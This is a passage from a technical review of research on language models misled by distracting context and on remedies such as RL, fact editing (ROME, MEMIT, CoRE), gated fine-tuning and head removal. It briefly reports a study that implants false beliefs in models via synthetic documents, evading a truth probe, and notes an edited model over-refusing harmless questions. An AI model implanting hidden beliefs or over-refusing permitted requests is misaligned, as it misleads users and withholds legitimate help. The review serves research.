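Distractors have more chances to mislead reasoning models, because a mistake in an early step can affect later ones. To study this, Lee and colleagues generated five responses to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, longer responses were more accurate on Musique and TauBench Retail but less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini. With hard distractors, they were less accurate on all four.

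One question was about the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. A model correctly identified the state as Texas, then turned to irrelevant passages about Tennessee, New York and Lake Superior. Its reasoning included the right answer, Fort Davis, but it settled on Austin because Austin is the state capital and Dell has its headquarters there, neither of which has anything to do with altitude.

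Comparing responses to the same question rules out the simplest objection, that hard questions produce both long responses and errors, but it does not prove that length causes the errors. A response that starts badly may become long through repeated attempts to repair it, and cutting it short would not make it correct. An experiment that fixed the amount of reasoning in advance would be more convincing.

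The more a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the less accurate they became. The distractor's length did not explain the longer responses, since across the data, longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs (a correlation of −0.115). The models apparently used the extra tokens to examine text that looked relevant. True but misleading context nearly always looks relevant, so it could well have the same effect.

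Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools and a procedure for working in several steps. These models did better than the plain ones on clean prompts but worse when distractors were present. Shafiei and colleagues had suggested written reasoning as a possible remedy for *TruthTrap*, where the models had to answer immediately. Lee and colleagues' results make that remedy less promising, at least for models without special training.

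RARE is meant to improve a model's reasoning as well as its answers. During training, the share of responses whose reasoning followed a distractor fell steadily, and the reward for correct answers rose further than it did under answer-only RL. These results support the method's premise, but the final scores differed only slightly and unevenly, which suggests that avoiding distractors in the reasoning did not always produce a better answer.

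A separate analysis measured attention on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant additions. One question only requires counting animals but also gives the probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. Qwen3-4B's attention to the added text was higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. That fits the idea that distractors compete with useful text for attention. But the extra attention could also be a result of the error, since a model that has already gone wrong may keep returning to the distractor. The masking experiments by Kukreja and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they changed the attention and observed the effect.

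### Independent tests of RL

In the most relevant independent result, Su and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, to make Qwen3-8B better at ignoring stray instructions. They chose RL because even models that obeyed such instructions gave a higher probability to good answers than to distracted ones, so RL could strengthen an existing preference. Their experiment compared the trained model with the untrained one, so it supports RL as a remedy but does not show that RL works better than supervised fine-tuning.

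That reasoning may not apply to true but misleading context. A model with little information about Jamalzadeh may give "Germany" a much higher probability than "Switzerland" when the context includes the sentence about his second marriage. RL would then have no correct preference to strengthen, and rewarding an occasional right answer might only change the model's guesses.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that its method improved robustness by up to 6.29% on problems unlike those used in training, and presents this as a sign of RL's potential. Its distractors were irrelevant rather than misleading. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same *MisleadQA* questions, one with SFT and one with RL, with a comparable amount of tuning for each method, and count misled answers and abstentions separately.

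## Can editing stored facts protect a model from misleading context?

Editing a fact into a model's weights might help with a particular question if the model doesn't already know the answer and the edit is strong enough to outweigh the misleading context. It would not teach the model that a sentence about 1998 doesn't answer a question about 1997. Inserted facts can also be fragile. In one benchmark, an editing method's success rate fell from 91% to 46% when the text before the prompt mentioned the old answer.

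### How an editor finds and changes a fact

Most fact-editing methods locate the layers where a model recalls a fact and change some of the weights there. Many later methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The search for the right layer to edit used 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", run through GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. With the noise still in place, internal states from a clean run were then restored one at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points.

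At that position, the *feed-forward* parts of the layers mattered more than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). Each feed-forward part has two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear step turn the model's current state into a vector $k$, called the *key*. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into a *value*, $v = Wk$, which the model adds to its state. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table, in which the key for "Space Needle" yields a value that encodes what the model has learned about the Space Needle.

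Unlike the rows of an ordinary table, all the entries share the same weights. Let the columns of $K$ be the stored keys and the columns of $V$ their values, so that $WK \approx V$. To change one entry, ROME finds a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $k_*$ is the key for the subject of the edit and $v_*$ is the new value. The constraint makes the edited key yield the new value exactly, while the rest of the formula keeps the other entries as close as possible to their old values. The solution is

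$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ describes how the stored keys are spread out, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The symbol $\top$ denotes the transpose, which turns columns into rows. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the new value and the one the old weights produce. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, as the constraint requires.

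To choose $k_*$, ROME places the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys. To choose $v_*$, it searches for a vector that would make the new answer probable if the layer produced it at the end of the name. The search penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "[subject] is a".

### How one edit affects a similar name

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit spreads. Let the first number in a value represent support for Germany and the second support for Switzerland. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. If Jamalzadeh's key is $(1, 0)$, the layer favours Germany, and the editor wants it to produce $(0, 1)$ instead. When $C$ is also the identity matrix,

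$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Jamalzadeh's key now yields $(0, 1)$. But suppose another writer, whose first wife really was German, has the similar key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit changes the output for this writer from $(0.8, 0.6)$, which favours Germany, to $(0, 1.4)$, which favours Switzerland.

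For any other key $k'$, the edit shifts the output by

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the second writer, $s = 0.8$, so 80% of the change meant for Jamalzadeh also applies to them. A writer with the key $(0, 1)$ would have $s = 0$, so the edit would not change the model's output about them.

The matrix $C$ helps to protect keys that went into its calculation. If the only stored keys are those of Jamalzadeh and the second writer, then

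$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $s$ for the second writer falls to exactly zero. But a third writer with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which played no part in calculating $C$, would have $s \approx -0.47$. Their output would move from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to about $(1.07, 0.33)$, and so from Switzerland to Germany. Real keys have more room to differ from one another, but a real model also has many more facts to protect.

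### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT relaxes ROME's strict constraint to a least-squares objective, so each edited key only has to come close to its new value. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $M_1$ the new values, the change to the original matrix $W_0$ is

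$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

Here $R$ contains the gap for each new fact, and $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is an average over a sample of the layer's ordinary keys. The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the method protects old facts at the expense of new ones. In the two-dimensional example, if $C_0$ is the identity matrix, Jamalzadeh's output would move only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

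MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and recalculates how much change is still needed after each one. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 correct facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. GPT-J's accuracy on these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and was 89.7% on reworded prompts. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left the model with only 21.0% of the new facts and almost none of the unrelated ones.

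### Why a true hint leaves nothing to correct

A fact editor takes a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport" and "baseball". The misleading sentence about Jamalzadeh is true, so there is no error for the editor to fix. Removing the fact from the weights would make the model less accurate, and the sentence would still be in the prompt.

The editor could instead insert the fact about his first marriage, but misled models do not always lack the fact they need. In the *MisleadQA* tests, true distractors misled models even on questions they had answered correctly without context.

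A model that has stored the correct answer but still follows a distractor misapplies the context, and it can make the same mistake on any subject. MEMIT could be used to add the minimum wages of 50 states over 30 years, since it has handled edits of far more than 1,500 facts. But those edits would not make the model better at comparing dates in questions about rents or election results.

The choice of key creates another problem. Language models process text from left to right, so the key computed at the name in "Jamalzadeh's first wife came from" is the same as it would be if the sentence continued with "second wife". Later layers must use the rest of the sentence to pick out the right marriage, and neither the ROME nor the MEMIT objective tests whether they do. An edit meant to produce "Switzerland" for the first wife could therefore produce it for the second wife too.

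### When a stored answer might outweigh the hint

Fact editing makes more sense for questions that a model can't answer, about seven in ten *TruthTrap* questions by the earlier rough estimate. Inserting the answer should make the model less likely to rely on the hint.

The edit would have to be strong, though. Suppose, as before, that the model treats added text as four times as likely to mention the right option as any given wrong one. If an edit raises Switzerland to 50% and leaves 16.7% for each of the other countries, the model answers correctly without context, but adding the sentence about Germany puts Germany ahead by 44% to 33%. If the edit raises Switzerland to 90%, Switzerland stays ahead by 82% to 12% after the same sentence. Edits are usually tested by prompting for the fact without any context, which may not distinguish these two cases.

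The calculation also assumes that the added text leaves the inserted fact intact. Kukreja and colleagues found that even unrelated text can weaken a model's support for an answer it has learned, and an inserted answer might be easier to disrupt.

To show that the remedy works, an experimenter would start with questions the model gets wrong without context, edit the correct answers into the model, and then add the misleading hints. The edited model should choose the hinted option less often than it did before the edit, and less often than a copy with unrelated edits. It should also still say "Germany" when asked about the second wife. Otherwise, the edit may only have made it say "Switzerland" whenever Jamalzadeh is mentioned. The studies below run parts of this test, but with other kinds of distracting text.

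### Reminders of the old answer undo many edits

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested whether edited facts survive when other text comes first. Their benchmark, CHED, builds on an existing set of false edits, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. For each of 21,782 edits, they searched the database Wikidata for words linked to the subject, the old answer or the new one. They favoured rare words, which disrupted edits more than common words did.

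GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each chosen word. For Jordan, one sentence is about FIBA regulating international competitions, which hints at basketball. Other sentences include the old answer itself, such as one about him starting to play basketball in high school. A model graded the sentences for coherence rather than truth.

The table shows how often an edit succeeded after 1,000 edits. Park and colleagues developed CoRE to make edits withstand context better.

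| Text before the prompt | Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | Llama-3-8B, CoRE | Mistral-7B, MEMIT | Mistral-7B, CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Names the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Has a word linked to the subject | 82.2% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Has a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
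| Names the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% | 84.0% | 88.9% |

CoRE changes how the editor searches for the new value. MEMIT already tries the prompt after several short texts, but they start with neutral words such as "Therefore" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses combinations of the subject, the old answer and the new answer instead. It also adds a penalty to the search:

$$L_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

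Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state in layer $\ell$ after the $i$-th text, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of values in each state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when different texts produce different states, so it favours an edit that works in much the same way whichever text comes first.

In Llama, CoRE cut the loss caused by words linked to the old answer from 18.2 points to 9.3. When the text named the old answer, the loss fell only from 44.5 points to 37.0. This second condition is more relevant to *TruthTrap*, where most hints point directly to a wrong option.

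CHED is probably a harsher test than *TruthTrap* for two reasons. First, its wrong answer is the one the model learned in its original training, so both the context and the weights support it. A model that had learned nothing about Jamalzadeh's marriages would have no old answer to return to. Second, the scoring is strict, because an edit counts as successful only if the next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. A model that gave the new answer and then went back to the topic of the previous sentence would fail.

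In a separate analysis, Park and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens. When the preceding text contained a word linked to the old answer, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time, which suggests that many models gave the new answer first and mentioned the old one later. When the same text came from the user in a chat, MEMIT's success fell to 73.9% and CoRE's fell from 93.8% to 84.9%. With random text from the user, MEMIT succeeded 87.4% of the time, so the content of the text mattered as well as its position.

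The lack of a truth check matters less here than in most of the training experiments, because putting only the linked word before the prompt did about as much damage as the whole sentence. MEMIT succeeded 73.2% of the time with the word alone and 72.7% with the sentence. The damage is therefore unlikely to depend on whether the sentence is true, so true sentences should have a similar effect.

Edits made with EMMET succeeded 78.0% of the time in Llama even after text that named the old answer, a much higher rate than with other editors. This may not mean that EMMET's edits resist context, because they had ruined the model's general abilities, and a model that repeats inserted answers regardless of the prompt will do well on this test.

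### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that edits often work through shortcuts. In one example, an edit changes the model's stored native language for the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

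They tested nine editing methods, all relatives of MEMIT, on two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. They also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked Qwen whether it was true or false. After the edit, the correct answer is "true". These are the results for MEMIT.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B gives the new answer after "is" | After "is not" | Qwen2.5-7B gives the new answer after "is" | After "is not" | Qwen2.5-7B gives the right verdict |
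|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

On the first dataset, an edited Qwen gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but labeled most of the same facts false on a true-or-false test. Across the nine methods, accuracy on this test was lower than the usual success rate in 32 of 36 comparisons.

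Liu and colleagues also used the editor to insert negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". On Multi-CounterFact, Llama then completed the positive versions of these statements with the negated answer, here "English", 81.5% of the time. They attribute this to an objective that rewards the model for producing the new answer and includes no examples where it should withhold that answer. The editor may therefore link "Darrieux" to "English" almost regardless of the words in between.

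The claim that all the methods fail on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. Some of the failures elsewhere may also reflect a general weakness with negation. An unedited model might complete "The capital of France is not" with "Paris" because the words often occur together.

A link of this kind between "Jamalzadeh" and "Switzerland" could nonetheless raise a model's score on *TruthTrap*. The benchmark question is about his first wife, and a model that output "Switzerland" whenever his name appeared would get it right despite the hint. That model would get the question about his second wife wrong, so a higher score on the original questions would not show that it had learned which marriage was which.

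### Inserting facts that models had got wrong

Many editing benchmarks insert false facts into a model, whereas the proposed remedy would insert true ones. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this remedy. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, put them to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and kept the questions that each model answered wrongly. They then used seven editing methods to correct about 2,000 wrong answers per model.

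This selection matters because older tests include many questions that the models already answer correctly. On three such tests, Llama-2-7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly before any edit. A fine-tuning method called FT-M scored nearly 100% on those tests, but it corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. MEMIT's score dropped similarly.

The two methods that corrected the most errors leave the original weights unchanged. One puts the new fact in the prompt, and the other, GRACE, keeps it in a separate memory. Among the methods that change weights, low-rank fine-tuning corrected the most errors, followed by ROME and MEMIT.

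The corrections often failed when the question took another form, such as multiple choice, yes-or-no or a reversed version. Averaged over five such forms, every method except adding the fact to the prompt improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Those methods may therefore do poorly on *TruthTrap*, which uses multiple choice. Most methods also did worse than the unedited model on questions that required reasoning from the new fact, such as where OpenAI's current chief scientist was born.

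The most encouraging result for editing concerns pressure from the user. Huang and colleagues told each edited model that its answer was wrong, up to ten times in a row. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scores for facts inserted by ROME and MEMIT barely changed, but in Llama-2-7B every method's score fell sharply. A model that resists this pressure may still be misled by a hint, because "your answer is wrong" doesn't suggest another answer. The score counted how often the model said "Yes", so a model inclined to say yes could look more robust than it was.

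### Thousands of documents for one fact

Training on many documents seems to implant a fact more deeply than a small edit does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept a false claim. They used the best of 20 persuasive system prompts; edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT; and fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents. A language model wrote these documents, which included articles and textbook passages, and all of them treated the claim as true. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop Llama from bringing up the claim when asked unrelated questions.

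The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to a new law of gravity. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F; the usual temperature is about 350°F. Some tests were indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others challenged the model in several ways. In one, the prompt told the model that its training had included something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. In another, Claude argued against the claim over four turns.

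AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without a coherent set of related beliefs. The best system prompts worked on indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents did best, and most claims held up when challenged, except some that contradicted basic knowledge. In a further test on Qwen3-32B with six of the claims, asking the model to reason for longer made little difference.

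The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed to replace one object with another. Each claim came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. AlphaEdit would be better suited to a simple fact like "Jamalzadeh's first wife was Swiss." The results therefore show that it handles complex claims badly, but are weaker evidence about how it handles simple ones.

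True facts that a model has never learned should also be easier to implant than false ones it has reason to reject. The closest cases in the study are events after the model's original training, about which it had learned nothing contradictory. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal states. When they implanted the facts by fine-tuning the model on documents, the classifier could not detect any of the false ones about these later events.

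Fine-tuning on varied documents therefore looks more promising than a direct edit for teaching a model about Josephine, though none of the challenges in this study was a true statement about something else. At 40,000 documents per fact, covering the 1,000 questions in *TruthTrap* would take 40 million documents, although fewer might be enough for facts that don't contradict anything the model has already learned.

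## Can a change to the parts of a model that handle context help?

A targeted change can make a model better at ignoring unhelpful context, provided it takes effect only when the context is a problem. The best example is Grft, a small trained add-on. It raised one model's accuracy from 45% to 69% when the prompt contained an on-topic passage without the answer, and it hardly affected accuracy when the context was useful. Cruder changes, such as removing the parts that copy from the prompt, make the model rely less on good context as well as bad.

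Unlike fact editing, these methods do not depend on a particular subject, so one change could in principle help with questions about both Jamalzadeh's marriages and Nebraska's wages.

### A correction that a gate switches on

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, designed Grft (gated representation fine-tuning) to leave the model's own weights frozen and adjust its internal state in one layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, that state $h$ is a list of 4,096 numbers. Grft replaces it with

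$$h' = h + g(h)\,R^\top\left(Wh + b - Rh\right), \qquad g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so $g$ works as a gate. The matrix $R$ takes four readings from the state, and $Wh + b$ gives their target values. The difference between the targets and the readings, scaled by the gate, goes back into the state. Suppose a reading is 2 and its target is 6. If the rows of $R$ are perpendicular and have length one, a gate value of 0.9 moves the reading to 5.6, and a value of 0.1 moves it to 2.4.

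The add-on has about 36,900 trainable numbers, compared with 6.7 billion weights in the model. To build its training set, Zeng and colleagues asked the model each question three times without context. They counted a question as known if all three answers were right and as unknown if all three were wrong. They made 400 examples from 100 questions of each kind.

| Does the model know the answer? | Context | Gate label | Response to learn |
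|---|---|---|---|
| No | Contains the answer | 0 | Answer from the context |
| Yes | Agrees with the model | 0 | Give the answer |
| Yes | Contradicts the model | 1 | Point out the conflict and give both answers |
| Yes | Unhelpful | 1 | Say so and answer from memory |

Training combines the usual supervised loss on the response with a loss on the gate, where $z$ is the gate label:

$$L_{\text{gate}} = -z \log g(h) - (1-z)\log\left(1-g(h)\right)$$

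The paper prints this formula without the minus signs, which would push the gate the wrong way, so that is presumably a misprint.

### Large gains on questions the model knows

ChatGPT wrote the contradictory passages in the test, which were false. The unhelpful passages were either random or "distracted", meaning the highest-ranked Wikipedia passage that did not contain the right answer. Of the three kinds, the distracted passages are the closest to context that is true but misleading. Most are probably true, and some must name a tempting rival answer, but the researchers did not check either point. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

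| Context | Untrained | All weights fine-tuned | Correction without gate | Grft | Grft, asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, short | 34.6 | 32.7 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 82.5 |
| False, long | 25.3 | 26.9 | 45.4 | 61.2 | 88.2 |
| Random passage | 53.1 | 54.1 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 97.7 |
| On-topic passage without the answer | 44.6 | 47.3 | 67.7 | 68.9 | 98.5 |
| Agrees with the model | 99.3 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
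| Answers an unknown question, short | 97.3 | 96.3 | 89.0 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| Answers an unknown question, long | 97.1 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

With good context (the last three rows), the correction lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points without the gate and hardly at all with it. The gate also raised accuracy by 16 points with long false passages. Fine-tuning all the weights achieved little, but 400 examples is a small set for that purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning on more data.

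In the last column, software finds responses that flag the context as contradictory or unhelpful and replaces them with the original model's answer to the question without the context. With on-topic passages, this added 30 points, so in at least 30% of cases the trained model had flagged the passage and still answered wrongly. Models in the *MisleadQA* tests also detected mismatches without answering correctly.

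The false-context scores should be read with caution, because the model learns to give both answers when it finds a conflict. A response that includes the false answer can presumably still count as correct. A multiple-choice test like *TruthTrap* would force the model to pick one answer.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed similar gains, with its accuracy on questions with on-topic passages rising from 39.6% to 66.4%. Llama-2 gained less on a different set of questions, where its accuracy with on-topic passages rose from 52.5% to 62.2%, about 10 points instead of 24.

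### The case that the training left out

Grft's examples and the tests both leave out cases where the model cannot answer the question and the context doesn't answer it either. Yet by the earlier rough estimate, about seven in ten *TruthTrap* questions with a hint are such cases.

When the model doesn't know the answer to a question, it learns to trust the context. A model that has never learned about Josephine would probably keep the gate nearly closed when the prompt mentions Margaret Egert, and then answer "Germany". A trainer could add such examples with a gate label of 1 and "insufficient information" as the response. But this would make the gate's task harder. With no stored answer to compare with the passage, the gate's value would have to depend on whether the passage fits the question.

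The gate may not do this now. In Llama-3, the researchers placed it at layer 0, where the model has done little processing. A gate that works this early may rely partly on surface cues, such as how a passage is written or how famous its subject is. The smaller gain on new questions would fit that explanation, though some of the skill carried over.

### Removing heads and amplifying neurons

Two methods from 2024 make simpler changes without a gate. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as one naming Rome as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found *memory heads*, which bring in the stored answer, and *context heads*, which copy the answer from the prompt.

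The PH3 method measures each head's influence separately. It runs the model on the false statement but replaces one head's output with what that head would produce if a placeholder stood in place of "Rome". All other heads keep their original outputs. The head's score is the resulting change in the gap between the probabilities of Rome and Paris. PH3 then sets the outputs of the chosen heads to zero, which has the same effect as setting some of their weights to zero.

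| Llama-2-7B on capital cities | Gives the stored answer | Gives the answer in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Heads removed to favour memory | 98.1% | 1.2% |
| Heads removed to favour context | 1.6% | 97.4% |

The same heads mattered for other facts. When Jin and colleagues removed heads to make Llama-2-7B favour its memory, the model's use of stored answers about official languages rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. PH3 therefore changes a general tendency, but all the conflicts involved false statements, and the researchers left irrelevant context for future work.

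Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, worked with *neurons*, single values inside the feed-forward parts. Let $v_0$ be a neuron's value when the model reads only the question, and $v_c$ its value when the model also reads the context. The neuron's score is

$$\int_{v_0}^{v_c} \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\,dv = P(v_c) - P(v_0)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the answer that the context supports. The score is the rise in that probability when this one neuron responds to the context. IRCAN selects up to 16 high-scoring neurons and multiplies their weights by a number between 2 and 20.

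This makes the model follow its context more closely, which is the opposite of what *TruthTrap* calls for. One multiple-choice test included explanations that ChatGPT had written in favour of wrong options, and the researchers counted those options as correct. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score rose from 55.0% to 76.1%, which means its accuracy by the original answer key fell from 45.0% to 23.9%.

Weight editing could instead weaken those neurons. Shi and colleagues switched them off, but only to confirm that they mattered. Some of the neurons also seem to affect other abilities, because amplifying them cut Llama-3-8B's score on school arithmetic from 50.7% to 36.9%.

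### Good and bad context use some of the same parts

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests why a permanent change is risky. They gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false statement about the same capital, and it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. When they blocked its attention to different words, the results indicated that it was copying the answer from the true statement and no longer recalling it from the name of the country. Removing heads that copy from context could therefore disable the mechanism that produced the right answer.

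The mask that Kukreja and colleagues applied to intrusion heads had the same drawback, because it also blocked useful context. Some parts of a model may still respond only to bad context, but neither PH3 nor IRCAN tests for them, because both select parts by how strongly each part promotes one source over the other, whether or not that source answers the question.

### Writing the context into the weights first

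Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, removed the context from the prompt and instead wrote the supplied facts into a temporary copy of the model's weights before asking the question. They reasoned that models seem to cope well with the vast number of facts they have learned that are irrelevant to any given question.

For a set of facts $K$, the copy takes a few steps of ordinary training:

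$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \alpha \nabla L(\theta_n, K)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for predicting the text of the facts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. An outer round of training adjusts the starting weights $\theta_0$ so that, after these steps, the copy answers well and restates only the facts that matter to the question.

The tests used short sets of invented facts and rules, such as "The cow is big" and "If something is big then it chases the dog". A distractor was a fact or rule not needed to answer the question. The distractors were true within the puzzle, but nobody chose them to suggest a wrong answer.

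With all the distractors included, the small GPT-2 model answered 82.5% of questions correctly with RECKONING, compared with 70.9% for a model fine-tuned to read the facts in the prompt. Models given no facts scored about 64% on these puzzles, so RECKONING's score was more than twice as far above that baseline as the fine-tuned model's. On the hardest questions, the larger GPT-2 XL scored 70.2% with RECKONING and 65% with the facts in the prompt, neither far above 64%.

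Unlike in most of the other experiments, each set of facts in the training data comes with several questions, so a fact that is a distractor for one question can be essential for another. The model therefore cannot succeed by rejecting a type of sentence. Without the instruction to restate only the relevant facts, accuracy with distractors was no better than accuracy without any facts.

But the method would write the whole context into the weights, including the sentence about Margaret Egert, and a model without knowledge of Josephine could still answer "Germany". It is also slow for single questions. With four training steps, answering one question took 0.97 seconds instead of 0.19, although answering 18 questions about the same facts took 1.48 seconds instead of 2.04.

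### Editing a habit: harmful answers

Two editing attempts unrelated to distractors show whether a small change can alter a model's general behaviour. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from answering harmful requests. Their method, DINM, finds the layer where the model's internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe response. It then trains one matrix in that layer on a single example, with a penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question.

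DINM also appends an instruction to every request, so the edit does not account for all of the improvement. These figures are the average shares of safe responses to the original request and to variations on it.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (calculated) | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Instruction only | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Edit only | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Both | 88.6% | 96.6% |

The edit alone still had a large effect, which extended to new harmful questions and new ways of disguising them. But the edited Mistral model also tended to refuse harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court. A model edited to resist misleading context might similarly reject context that answers the question.

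### Editing a habit: invented software packages

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that help programmers but sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. Correcting this error requires a more selective change, because the model must still recommend real packages.

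Their method, BOUND, first calculates how strongly the model favours invented names over real ones:

$$R = \log \sum_{i \in H} e^{z_i} \; - \; \lambda \log \sum_{j \in G} e^{z_j}$$

The $z$ values are the model's logits, $H$ covers the invented names, $G$ covers the real ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the real ones count. BOUND finds the five weight matrices that $R$ is most sensitive to and trains low-rank adapters on them. The training makes real names more likely and invented names less likely, and penalises other changes in the model's predictions.

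After training on 50 prompts, three models invented an average of 15.3% of the packages they recommended on new prompts, down from 44.2%. The share of answers with at least one real package rose slightly, from 80.5% to 82.3%. The share of invented packages fell less in other tasks, from 33.4% to 22.0% in installation commands and from 26.2% to 22.8% when the models wrote code.

The balance between the goals mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues left out the term that rewards real names, the share of answers with a real package dropped to 15%, because the models largely stopped recommending packages. ROME, the fact editor, had a similar effect on Llama-3.1, where only 1.5% of answers to new prompts contained a real package. MEMIT barely changed the share of invented packages.

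Small changes can therefore alter a general habit, but the two methods that did so resemble fine-tuning more than fact editing, because both train a few chosen matrices on examples of good responses. The choice of matrices mattered. In a smaller test, the invented share was 15.1% with the matrices BOUND selected and 21.5% with matrices selected at random.

Misleading context is a harder target than either habit because whether a true sentence misleads depends on the question. A package exists or not regardless of what the user asks, and BOUND's test did not even require a real package to suit the task.

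BOUND's training could handle this with paired questions about Jamalzadeh's two wives, like those suggested earlier for supervised fine-tuning. With the sentence about Margaret Egert in the prompt, the training would make "Switzerland" more likely and "Germany" less likely when the question is about the first wife, and do the reverse for the second.

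## Does a model trained to resist misleading context also ignore useful context?

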